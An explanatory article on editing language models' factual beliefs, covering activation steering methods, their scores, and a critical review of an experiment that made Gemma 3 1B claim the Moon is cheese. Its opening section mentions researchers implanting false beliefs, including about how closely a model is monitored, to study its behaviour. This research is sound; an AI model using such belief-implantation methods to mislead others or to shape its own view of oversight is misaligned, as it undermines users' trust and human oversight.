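# Editing a language model's factual beliefs by activation steering and distillation, and what else changes

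## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model asserts on one matter while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It learns what it can state about the world, such as that Paris is in France, by training on a very large body of writing, and it contains no list of facts that an editor could correct. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) gave one of the early formal definitions of the task. Its example was a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. The goal was for the model to answer "Windhoek" instead, even when the question was reworded, and to keep every other answer the same. Here "Namibia" is the original fact, meaning what the model asserted before the edit, and "Windhoek" is the new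 fact, though in general either one may be false.

Some edits correct outdated facts, because retraining a large model to fix one answer is too expensive. Safety researchers also use editing to replace a model's knowledge of hazardous topics with wrong information, and to build test models that hold a chosen false belief, such as one about how closely anyone monitors them, to see how they act. Editing also helps researchers study how a model represents knowledge, because a change that flips an answer suggests which parts of the network produced it.

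### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Moon is made of", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to Google's *Gemma explained*. Most common words are a single token, so the prompt is about five tokens long. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In Gemma 3 1B, the billion-parameter version that an amateur experimenter later got to describe a Moon made of cheese, each vector has 1,152 numbers.

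The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 3 1B. A layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, so that the vector at "made" can come to reflect that the sentence is about the Moon. The feed-forward part, which papers often call the MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites anything. Each computes an amount and adds it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in a formula that comes, in slightly simpler notation, to

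hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is a token's vector after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds there and fₗ is what the feed-forward part adds. The vector at a given token and layer is an activation. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Only the last token matters for the next word. Each position can draw on earlier positions and not on later ones, so the vector at "of" is the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. After the final layer the model rescales this vector (the step LN below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that they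 become probabilities:

p = softmax(U · LN(h))

Because the model exponentiates the scores, the ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, and it grows exponentially with that difference. If "rock" scores four points above "cheese", the model gives "rock" e⁴ times the probability, or about 55 times. An edit that raises "cheese" by eight points relative to "rock" reverses those odds. Nothing else in the model has to change, so a single false completion is weak evidence of an edited belief.

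### What counts as a belief

In this field, a model "believes" a claim if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true. It gives the same answer when the question is reworded, in a long conversation or in the middle of a programming task, and it relies on the claim when reasoning about other things. This definition applies whether or not the model has experiences or convictions. Belief can also be a matter of degree. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

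A small case shows how a model's output can differ from the knowledge behind it. Since every layer writes into the same residual stream, one can apply the unembedding matrix partway through the stack and see which tokens score highest at that point. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, on the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The first trace of the right answer, "Cape" (probably the start of "Cape Town"), entered the top ten tokens at layer 39, and "South" took the lead at layer 42. They then edited the weights at layer 17 to get "Germany". The model produced "Germany", but that token already led at layer 24. This is one sentence on an old model, but if the edit had only replaced one birthplace with another in whatever the model knows about Musk, one would expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the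 old one.

It is not clear that a language model has beliefs to edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which concern this question. A model trained on text by many writers may work more like a simulator of many speakers than like a single speaker, so an edit could change what one simulated speaker asserts and miss the others. Later training towards truthful answers does push a model towards a somewhat coherent view of the world, but nobody knows how far. Confidence is also hard to edit because a model can express it in two ways. It can give the answer "cheese" a probability of 80 per cent, or it can give nearly all its probability to the sentence "Cheese, I am 80% sure of it", and an edit that changes the probability of an answer may not change the confidence stated in words.

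When an edited model gives contradictory answers about the Moon, the editing method may be at fault, or the model's answers may have been inconsistent before the edit. Asking the unedited model the same questions can help distinguish these possibilities.

### Where an editor can intervene

The easiest place to edit a fact is the prompt. An editor can put a sentence such as "In this world the Moon is made of cheese" before the question, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training, also called parameters). The edit lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt. The sentence also competes with what the model learned in training, and Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* that a model's predictions do not always follow the prompt.

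Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. As *VERS* (2026) describes the method, extra code adds a direction to the residual stream, and the later layers compute from the altered vector. The weights do not change, so the edit is temporary. Once the code is switched off, the original fact returns for the next fresh prompt, and a second copy of the model without the code never had the new fact. However, text from a steered run stays in the conversation, where the model continues to read it.

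Changing the weights makes the edit permanent. De Cao and colleagues write it as θ′ = θ + Δθ, where θ is the original weights and Δθ is the change the edit makes to them. Every copy of the edited file then carries the new fact, with no added sentence or code. Anyone who still has the original file can undo the edit by reloading it, and anyone who has Δθ can subtract it. The tool by Benz and colleagues has a switch that turns an edit on and off for comparison. Someone who has only the edited file would have to make another edit in the opposite direction, which might not fully reverse the first.

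The system built by Mitchell and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into this division, because it leaves the original model untouched and keeps the edits in a separate memory. A small classifier estimates whether a question falls under any stored edit. If it does, another model answers the question with that edit included in its input. Deleting an edit from the memory undoes it.

Distillation can move a temporary edit into a model's weights. It trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs, usually its probabilities for the next token. A common measure of the mismatch is KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. If the teacher is a steered model and the student is an unsteered copy, the student can end up with the new fact in its weights, or as much of it as the teacher's outputs revealed.

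"Distillation" is also used in a sense that involves no teacher or student model. In the repository *matrix steering vector research*, which holds the code for the cheese-Moon experiment, the author describes changing model beliefs "using high-regularization distillation". The method fits a matrix to activations by ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty λ on the squared size of the matrix. A large λ filters noise out of the fit, much as a still removes impurities, and the author calls the resulting behaviour the "Distillation Regime". "Strong-penalty regime" is a safer name because it reserves "distillation" for training a student on a teacher's outputs.

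### How far an edit should reach

Whichever of these methods is used, the editor has to decide which answers should change. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. If the edit is that the Moon is made of cheese, the scope includes the direct question, "What is the Moon made of?", and rewordings such as "Name the main material of the lunar surface". It also includes questions about implied facts, such as what a mine on the Moon would yield, even if they don't mention what the Moon is made of. Answers about what Mars is made of or how to make cheddar must not change. Any change outside the scope is called a collateral change.

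Questions near the edge of an edit's scope are the difficult ones. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, the edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is then within scope, even though the correct answer is a country rather than the name the edit supplied. Other questions closely resemble the edit but are outside its scope. For example, an edit to the ship class of USS *Lawrence* should not change the model's answers about USS *Sumner*. Similarly, an edit about the Moon should not change its answers about Mars, another rocky body that appears in many of the same sentences.

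Papers on editing commonly report three scores, which *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) calls efficacy (the new fact appears on the original request), generalization (it appears on rewordings) and locality (unrelated behaviour stays the same). In the paper's example, an edit to someone's birthplace should carry over to rewordings without changing the person's employer. A method can score high on one measure and low on another. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the paper's own method reached at least 0.955 on efficacy and 0.981 on locality, but only 0.217 to 0.472 on generalization, so most of its edits were too narrow. ROME, an older method, had the opposite problem on one of those models, Qwen3-8B. Its edits carried over to rewordings more often than not, but its locality was 0.20 or lower.

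None of these three scores would detect a failure about the lunar mine. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further updates that an edited fact implies. It also introduced a benchmark for them, which prominent editing methods often failed.

A benchmark of that kind needs an answer key, but for many false facts there is no correct one. Hase and colleagues use the example of a Moon made of cheese. This new fact doesn't determine whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it to the public as rock. It doesn't determine what happens to the tides either. The Moon is roughly three times as dense as cheese, so a cheese Moon of the same size would have about a third of the mass and raise much weaker tides. But the mass and the tides could stay the same if the Moon were bigger or the cheese were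 extraordinarily dense.

The same problem arises with edits that are not absurd. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis proposed settling such cases by asking which possible world is most similar to the actual one. Hase and colleagues grant that this works well for some examples but find it no help with others, and it seems unlikely to help with the example of dense cheese. They add that rational readers interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe, so two readers with different background beliefs can properly draw different conclusions from the same fact.

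Researchers can work out the single correct result of an edit if they define the world that the training text describes. Hase and colleagues generated sentences about a partly invented world and set the dependencies between its facts by hand. For example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. They trained a model from scratch on those sentences and used Bayesian probability theory to calculate the probabilities it should assign after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently diverged from the calculated ones. This is a fair test of an editing method, but only for a small world whose rules have been written down.

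For the real Moon, the editor has to decide the scope of the edit, preferably in writing and beforehand. Slocum and colleagues do this with a "universe context", which describes in several paragraphs a world where the new fact holds, including supporting background and likely consequences. One of their false facts is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and the description can specify whether the Earth's year changes length or some mechanism preserves it. An editor of the Moon could likewise specify ordinary cheese and weak tides, or dense cheese and normal tides. This choice determines how to grade a model that predicts weaker tides after the edit: the prediction is a correct inference if the description specified ordinary cheese, but a collateral change if it specified dense cheese.

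## Steering a model towards a new fact

Once an editor has decided which answers should change, the simplest way to change them while the model runs is to add a fixed vector to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the steering strength.

### Building and adding the vector

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built v from a single pair of prompts. Their method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones to get v. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts have in common. ActAdd then adds αv to the activations entering that layer when the model processes a user's prompt, aligning v with the start of the prompt. The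 steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

A vector from one pair also picks up accidents of wording, so later work usually averages over many examples. The result is a difference of means:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

where the h⁺ are activations from texts that express the target and the h⁻ are activations from texts that don't. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, used 72 texts of each kind per concept. For the Moon, one set could describe it as cheese and the other as rock.

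Steering is useful only within a limited range of strengths α. When Wu and colleagues increased α on two Gemma 2 chat models, the answers became steadily less relevant to the instruction, regardless of the method used to produce the vector. At the earlier layers they tested, the target concept first became more prominent and then less prominent as α increased. The effect also depends on the layer. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL with a vector for weddings, the effect was strongest at layer 6, where over 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

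Turner and colleagues also ran an early test for unintended changes. GPT-2 XL completed 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of general knowledge, with and without the wedding vector. Across a range of K, the vector made a negligible difference to how often the right word appeared among the model's top K predictions. This result is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-2 XL is an old model with only 1.5 billion parameters and the wedding vector was not meant to contradict anything the model knew. The steering was also weak, since the paper's standard wedding vector has α = 1, while the team usually searched between 3 and 20.

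### Why one push suits a topic better than a fact

A short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the push comes after the last layer, and ignore the rescaling step. The score of a word is then the dot product of h with that word's row of the unembedding matrix, which we can call u. Adding αv changes the gap between "cheese" and "rock" by

α (u_cheese − u_rock) · v

and h does not appear in this expression. "Cheese" gains the same advantage over "rock" whether the prompt is about the Moon, Mars or a quarry. That is fine for a topic or a tone, because someone who wants a model to talk about weddings wants it to do so whatever the prompt. A fact concerns one subject and one relation. If the push comes at an earlier layer, the layers above respond to it differently in different contexts, but v itself still contains no test for whether the prompt is about the Moon.

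By the same formula, a push that changes the answer to one wording of a question may fail on another. If "rock" leads by four points on one wording and by ten on another, an eight-point push changes only the first answer. A larger α would change both, but would do more damage elsewhere.

Prompts don't act on a model like a constant push. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response through a model with and without a steering instruction in front of it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic moved the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They therefore replaced the constant strength with one that depends on the activation:

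h′ = h + α · ReLU(h · w + c) · v

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a token whose activation doesn't match the learned vector w gets no push at all.

A model can state a false claim and then return to the original fact a few words later. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B-it's answer with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the chat model's most likely continuation is "Just kidding!", followed by the truth. In a 2025 experiment on this behaviour, researchers optimised steering vectors on single examples and compared them with a difference-of-means vector. All the vectors removed phrases like "Just kidding!", but the model never continued the false story and instead switched to correct information without warning. The researchers then measured how probable various texts were under the base model, the version without chat training, with truthful answers placed before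 them. Text that stayed false throughout was by far the least probable, while text that switched from false to true was much closer to ordinary truthful text. These vectors were not built to install a particular fact, but the results are a reason to read several sentences of a steered answer, because the model may state the new fact and then return to the original one.

### What to add, and which activations should get it

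Li and colleagues divide the difficulty into two problems. The write problem is choosing what to add so that the model produces the new fact, and the address problem is choosing which activations to add it to. An edit can fail because it adds the right vector on the wrong prompts, or because the vector it adds on the right prompts is too weak or points the wrong way. Plain vector addition adds the same vector on every prompt, so it leaves the address problem unsolved.

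REMEDI, an early method for facts, uses the subject's name as the address. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, change the activation of one token at one layer:

h′ = h_entity + W h_attribute + b

Here h_entity is the activation at the name, such as "Anita", and h_attribute is the model's average activation over a phrase such as "is a lawyer". Training finds a single matrix W and vector b that work for many names and attributes. It rewards completions that fit the new attribute, can penalise the completion that was more likely before, and uses KL divergence to discourage changes to the model's predictions in the text between the name and the answer.

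REMEDI was tested on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which had to pick a person's occupation from 28 candidates. With a sentence of biography in the prompt, REMEDI raised accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent. With only a first name, accuracy rose from 5 to 66 per cent. The edits could also change other details. When REMEDI gave Leonhard Euler the attribute of working in opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice who studied in Rome. Whether a new birthplace is within the edit's scope depends on what the editor specified. REMEDI also needs someone to find the name in the text, and GPT-J would use the altered activation to answer every later question about Euler, including one about his parents.

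### SAKE: mapping many wordings at once

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel et al., 2025) argues that editing methods overfit because they represent a fact by a single prompt. SAKE uses a collection of prompts instead. The method would apply to the Moon as follows.

A language model such as GPT-4 first writes about a hundred rewordings of "The Moon is made of", each ending just before the answer. The editor can also add prompts about facts the edit implies, such as "A mine on the Moon would produce". SAKE runs the unedited model on every prompt and saves the last-layer activation at the final token as the source activation. It then runs the model on the same prompts, each preceded by an instruction not to mention rock and to repeat a sentence in which the Moon is made of cheese. The model would now continue with "cheese", and its last-layer activations at the final token are the targets.

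Next, SAKE computes a map from the source activations to the targets. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If both distributions are normal, the best map has an exact formula:

m(h) = Ah + b

A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

b = μₜ − Aμₛ

where μₛ and μₜ are the means of the source and target activations, and Σₛ and Σₜ are their covariance matrices, which record how the activations spread around those means. This is an affine map, the same form that the cheese-Moon experiment fits by ridge regression. With activations of only one number, it reduces to

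m(h) = μₜ + (σₜ/σₛ)(h − μₛ)

where σ is a standard deviation. A constant push would move the centre from μₛ to μₜ and leave the spread alone. SAKE's map also stretches or shrinks the spread, so different wordings move by different amounts. A hundred or so prompts can't determine a full covariance matrix for GPT-2 XL, whose activations have 1,600 numbers, and the calculation needs a regularisation term to be stable.

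SAKE decides whether to apply an edit by measuring how far a new prompt's embedding (a vector summarising the prompt) lies from the centre of the training prompts. If the distance is below a threshold ε, SAKE replaces the activation h with m(h) at the last layer. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. A larger ε applies the edit to more rewordings, but also to more unrelated prompts. Each edit has its own map m, so an editor can delete one without affecting the others.

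Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts. They compared it with ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite feed-forward weights, and with a version of ActAdd that used SAKE's distance test. They also tried adding a constant vector, μₜ − μₛ, computed from the same activations as SAKE's map and subject to the same distance test. The scores are percentages.

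| Method | Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 60.0 | 36.6 | 67.2 |
| ActAdd | GPT-2 XL | 85.0 | 29.8 | 82.8 |
| Constant push | GPT-2 XL | 85.1 | 35.5 | not reported |
| SAKE | GPT-2 XL | 97.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| ROME | Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.5 |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 74.4 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| ActAdd | Llama 2 7B | 90.1 | 33.7 | 81.5 |
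| Constant push | Llama 2 7B | 91.1 | 40.7 | not reported |
| SAKE | Llama 2 7B | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |

The constant push is the most informative comparison. It used the same address as SAKE, so its loss of 41 to 49 points in generalization comes from the write. It usually worked on the original wording but failed on others, as the calculation about score gaps would suggest. MEMIT's scores are harder to interpret because it had to hold all its edits at once, while the other methods made one edit at a time.

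Implied facts were harder for every method. On Popular, the part of the ripple-effects benchmark about well-known subjects, SAKE got 50 per cent of one kind of two-step question right with GPT-2 XL and 44 per cent with Llama 2, compared with 39 and 28 per cent for ROME. The constant push came within about two points of SAKE on GPT-2 XL but got only 21 per cent on Llama 2, so the evidence against it is weaker here than for rewordings. SAKE's address also matched many prompts it should have excluded. On questions about a different relation of the edited subject, SAKE scored only 58 per cent with GPT-2 XL and 57 per cent with Llama 2.

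When prompts cast doubt on the new fact, for example by insisting that the old answer was right, SAKE still produced the new answer in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. A model that had only been told to imagine the new fact gave it in 4 per cent or fewer. This is weak evidence of belief, because SAKE intervenes after the last layer, and the model may have fully processed the objection before the map overwrites the result. For the same reason, no layer can use the new fact to work out a consequence. The layers receive "cheese" as input only after the model has written the word, so a correct answer about the lunar mine has to come from the map itself.

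### MEGA: choosing the layers

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, moved the intervention to earlier layers and used existing edits to decide where. For each attention and feed-forward part of the model, they measured how much its output raised the log-probability of a word y:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

where h is the residual stream before that part and c is what the part adds. They calculated this before and after edits by ROME, MEMIT, finetuning and prompting, with about 50 successes and 50 failures for each method. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most of the work of promoting the new answer. Attention and feed-forward parts together suppressed the old one.

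The MEGA method collects source and target activations as SAKE does, but across a range of layers. The range is layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 (numbered from 0) for CounterFact, and layers 13 to 31 of Llama 2 7B's 32. MEGA compresses the activations to the 512 directions in which they vary most and fits a transport map in that smaller space. When a prompt passes SAKE's distance test, MEGA applies the map to the residual stream just after attention has added its output.

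On 120 CounterFact edits, MEGA scored 0.99 for efficacy, 0.93 for generalization and 0.87 for locality with GPT-2 XL, while SAKE scored 0.99, 0.85 and 0.83. With Llama 2, MEGA scored 0.99, 0.91 and 0.89, and MEMIT, making one edit at a time, scored 1.00, 0.83 and 0.94. MEGA was therefore better than MEMIT on rewordings but worse at leaving other facts unchanged.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from using attribution to choose the layers. Steering layers 0 to 25 of GPT-2 XL mostly failed, with an efficacy of 0.22, and steering feed-forward outputs had an efficacy of at most 0.05 in every range. Both results fit the attribution analysis. But layers 31 to 47 did just as well as the chosen 15 to 40, with the same average score of 0.958. The choice mattered much more when Cao and colleagues steered only attention outputs, where moving to the later range cut efficacy from 0.98 to 0.23.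 Attribution seems to identify the layers where attention carries the edit, but steering the residual stream can work in more than one range.

MEGA did not solve the problem of implied facts. On 120 edits from Popular, its average score tied with SAKE's at 0.50 on GPT-2 XL. On Llama 2 it scored 0.42, below ROME's 0.50 and MEMIT's 0.48. Scialanga and colleagues had reported that SAKE scored 44 per cent on two-step questions with Llama 2, but Cao and colleagues measured 13 per cent. They used a smaller, specially balanced set of edits and a different model to write the paraphrases, either of which might explain some of the drop.

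### ALOE: an address inside the model

SAKE and MEGA both rely on an external test of the whole prompt. ALOE trains the address and builds it into one feed-forward layer, so it changes the model itself and is no longer steering in the temporary sense. If W is a weight matrix in that layer, the edited layer computes, in slightly simpler notation,

Wh + Σᵢ gᵢ(h) wᵢ

gᵢ(h) = φ(κᵢ(aᵢ · h/‖h‖ − τᵢ))

Each edit i has a write direction wᵢ and an address aᵢ. The gate gᵢ compares the direction of the layer's input h with the address. The function φ makes the gate exactly zero when the match is well below the threshold τᵢ, and κᵢ sets how sharply the gate opens.

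Li and colleagues train the addresses on rewordings of the request, unrelated prompts, and prompts about the same subject with a different relation. They then adjust the addresses using activations recorded while the model generates text, because these differ from activations on ready-made prompts. After setting the thresholds, they fit all the write directions together so that a partly open gate for one edit interferes less with another edit.

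A single edited model held between 839 and 1,301 edits. The gates largely explain why ALOE missed most rewordings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gates for CounterFact edits opened to an average of 0.86 on the original requests but only 0.057 on rewordings, so most rewordings never received the write. AlphaEdit, another method that changes weights, made the opposite tradeoff on the same model and benchmark, scoring 0.81 for generalization and 0.33 for locality.

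On CounterFact with Llama 2 7B, ALOE scored 0.29 on generalization and SAKE scored 0.82. The comparison is rough because SAKE handled one edit at a time, while ALOE handled 839 at once. Addresses are likely to be narrower when there are hundreds of facts to separate.

### Steering compared with prompting and finetuning

AxBench compared steering with finetuning and with the simpler option of writing a prompt. Wu and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a low grade on any of them pulled it down sharply. Prompting averaged 0.894. LoReFT, a finetuning method that trains a small change to the activations, scored 0.741, and full finetuning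 scored 0.676 on the smaller model. Steering by difference of means scored 0.239.

Directions from sparse autoencoders did worse still, at 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to break activations down into a large dictionary of features, few of them active at once. Later work disputes that result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the score by choosing features for their effect on the model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but it chooses the best of 20 strengths for each feature, while a prompt has no strength to tune. Heyman and Vandeputte also report that their token-by-token method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

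The broadest recent comparison is less encouraging. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two sizes of Gemma 2 and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety, truthfulness and fluency. No activation steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage on the paper's combined measure. For most methods, side effects grew as the steering got stronger.

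Prompting performs differently when a model has to assert a false fact, which none of these benchmarks tests. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, a prompt with 16 worked examples of edits had an efficacy of 0.99 on GPT-2 XL and 1.00 on Llama 2, about the same as MEGA. But its locality was only 0.17 and 0.34, and the model nearly always abandoned the new fact when a later sentence cast doubt on it. Part of steering's advantage here comes from the distance test, which prevents MEGA from steering on unrelated prompts. An editor could use the same test to decide when to add the examples. On Popular, prompting did better than MEGA with Llama 2 at leaving the answer unchanged when the question was about the edited subject but a different relation, scoring 0.86 to MEGA's 0.33.

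## The experiment that made a model say the Moon is cheese

Artem Herasymenko's forum post *Iterative Matrix Steering* describes an experiment to make Gemma 3 1B say that the Moon is made of cheese. The experiment grew out of an attempt to change a model's knowledge without gradient descent, the usual method of training networks through many small adjustments. Herasymenko instead used ridge regression to solve directly for an affine map, h′ = hWᵀ + b, at each layer, and reports that the whole fit takes seconds on a laptop.

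### From sentence pairs to a map

The data are pairs of prompts, one with the target concept and one without it. For the Moon, Herasymenko gives the example pair "The truth is that the Moon made of cheese" and "The fact is that the Moon made of metal". The dataset itself omits "is" before "made" and uses "metal", although the original fact is that the Moon is made of rock. A second demonstration switches the model from one language to another, using pairs that give the same sentence in both languages.

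The model reads both sentences of each pair while the code records its activations. Activations from the sentences without cheese are the source X, and those from the cheese sentences are the target Y. Unlike SAKE's prompts, these sentences already contain the answer. If the code records activations at the end of the sentence, the targets come from a model that has just read "cheese", and its state may differ from that of a model about to write it.

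The regression is "centred", which means that it first subtracts the average source activation μₓ from every source and the average target activation μᵧ from every target. Calling the results X̃ and Ỹ, it looks for the matrix that minimises the fitting error plus the penalty:

‖Ỹ − X̃Wᵀ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The standard solution, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, also use, is

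Wᵀ = (X̃ᵀX̃ + λI)⁻¹ X̃ᵀỸ

b = μᵧ − μₓWᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Putting b back into the map gives

h′ = μᵧ + (h − μₓ)Wᵀ

The map subtracts the average source activation from an activation h, multiplies the difference by W, and adds the average target activation. If W were the identity matrix, this would reduce to h + (μᵧ − μₓ), the constant push described earlier, so any advantage over that push must come from W.

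Each layer gets its own map, fitted in order because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer's map has already moved an activation most of the way from metal to cheese, a second map fitted to the unedited model would apply the full move again and overshoot. So the procedure fits the first map, reruns the prompts with that map switched on, fits the second map to the resulting activations, and repeats this for each later layer. When the model later answers a question, the code applies all the maps.

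Herasymenko credits this layer-by-layer fitting with keeping the text coherent. The one direct test of the idea, on a different task, found only a small benefit. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) fitted maps in the same order to make models less toxic, using a separate straight-line map for each number in the activation. A classifier judged about 4.1 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's continuations toxic without steering, 0.56 per cent with maps fitted in order, and 0.65 per cent with maps fitted to all layers at once. The difference between the two fits was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On Llama 3 8B, the ordered fit did slightly worse on one of their two toxicity measures.

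### How much of the model the edit touches

The method alters only some of the numbers in an activation. Herasymenko reports steering between 20 and 300 "neurons" in a typical layer. Sometimes a layer needed no steering, which Herasymenko attributes to the layer below having already made the change. The fact edit steered 6,636 neurons across the whole model, compared with 2,568 for switching language.

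The post calls the method sparse. If a neuron here means one of the 1,152 numbers in an activation, the 26 layers have 29,952 neurons, and the cheese edit changed about 22 per cent of them, or 255 per layer on average. The language switch changed about 9 per cent. By that count, replacing one fact about one object changed more than twice as many neurons as switching the language of everything the model writes. A narrow edit would ideally change fewer neurons than a broad one, although the number of neurons steered doesn't measure how far each one moved.

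The post gives no rule for choosing the neurons, which makes the count harder to interpret. By contrast, AURA, an older method that Rodríguez and colleagues used as a comparison, changes only activations whose values separate toxic from harmless text better than chance. A similar rule applied to cheese and metal would select neurons that respond to food as well as any related to the Moon.

### Two regimes and a transcript

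According to Herasymenko, the steered model's behaviour depends heavily on λ. When λ is low, the model contradicts itself, with output such as "The moon is made of rock... I mean cheese." The post calls this "Conflict Mode". When λ is above about 1,500, the contradictions mostly stop and the model defends the false claim at length. The post says that only the main component of meaning survives under this strong penalty.

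A λ of 1,500 could be a stronger or weaker penalty in another experiment, because its effect depends on its size relative to X̃ᵀX̃, which is a sum over all the prompts. The same λ is a weaker penalty when there are more prompts or larger activations, so we can't tell from the values alone how much stronger 1,500 is than the λ = 1 that Cheng and Kriegeskorte used.

The main evidence for the strong-penalty regime is an answer to the question "Is the Moon made of cheese?" The steered model answers with "a resounding *yes*" and introduces a "layered, layered explanation", followed by numbered sections with headings and bullet points, the usual format of a chat model's explanations.

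The form is much better than the content. The first section is about the Moon's shape, which nobody had asked about. It says that ancient Greek astronomers believed the Moon was a sphere, which is true of several of them, and then that this sphere consisted of a "cheese" that was solid, dark and powdery. Real lunar dust is a dark powder, and the next heading mentions dust, so the model seems to be reproducing learned information about the Moon's surface and attaching the word "cheese" to it. The second section gives a circular explanation, that the cheese element is most commonly associated with "Lunar" cheese. The word "layered" occurs four times in a few sentences.

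No step of the model's answer gives a reason why the Moon would be cheese or works out a consequence. A model that had become more likely to agree, and to write "cheese", could produce the same text by filling in its usual template for an explanation. The transcript therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Herasymenko's description of the model as rationalising the falsehood, or the suggestion that the map forces it onto a path where the false claim appears logical.

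In the edit's favour, the quoted answer keeps to the cheese claim for several sentences, whereas the steered model in the Einstein experiment soon went back to the truth. Perhaps the map, which acts at many layers, keeps steering the text towards the new fact. Or a model with only a billion parameters may be worse at recovering from a false opening. Letting the unsteered Gemma 3 1B continue from the same opening sentence would help to decide between these explanations.

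### Trouble with the dataset

Herasymenko found the fact edit much harder to build than the language switch, and attributes this to the dataset. A French sentence and its English translation differ at every word, so the change of language is clear in the activations. Two sentences about the Moon's composition differ by only a word or two, so the regression has to separate the small difference between cheese and metal from the larger variation in phrasing across the dataset. According to this explanation, a large λ is needed mainly because the signal is so faint.

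Each pair of prompts could cover only one or two associations, and longer prompts made the results worse. An editor who also wanted the model to mention cheese mines and cheese dust would have to write separate pairs for each. Herasymenko concludes that covering most of the Moon's associations would take a huge dataset.

The prompts contain accidental grammatical errors because Herasymenko is not a native speaker of English. Correcting them slightly weakened the edit, so they stayed in. Using "truth" in one sentence of a pair and "fact" in the other slightly strengthened the edit. The proposed explanation is that imperfect sentences act as noise, which stops the regression from fitting the sentence structure, so it captures the link between the Moon and cheese instead.

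That is possible, and adding noise to training data is known to reduce overfitting. But the post gives no figure for either effect, and almost any rewording of such a delicate dataset might shift the result slightly either way. A test would need several corrected versions and several flawed ones. If the flawed versions consistently did better, by more than versions of the same kind differed from each other, the errors would need explaining. If not, Herasymenko probably just happened to correct a set of prompts that worked well.

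### Missing measurements and controls

The post's evidence is sample output. It doesn't report benchmark scores, how often the edit worked, or results for a range of λ values, so readers can't tell whether the cheese answer is typical or the best of many attempts. Nobody seems to have published a replication. When readers asked how precise the edit was, Herasymenko mostly answered with predictions about what the model would say.

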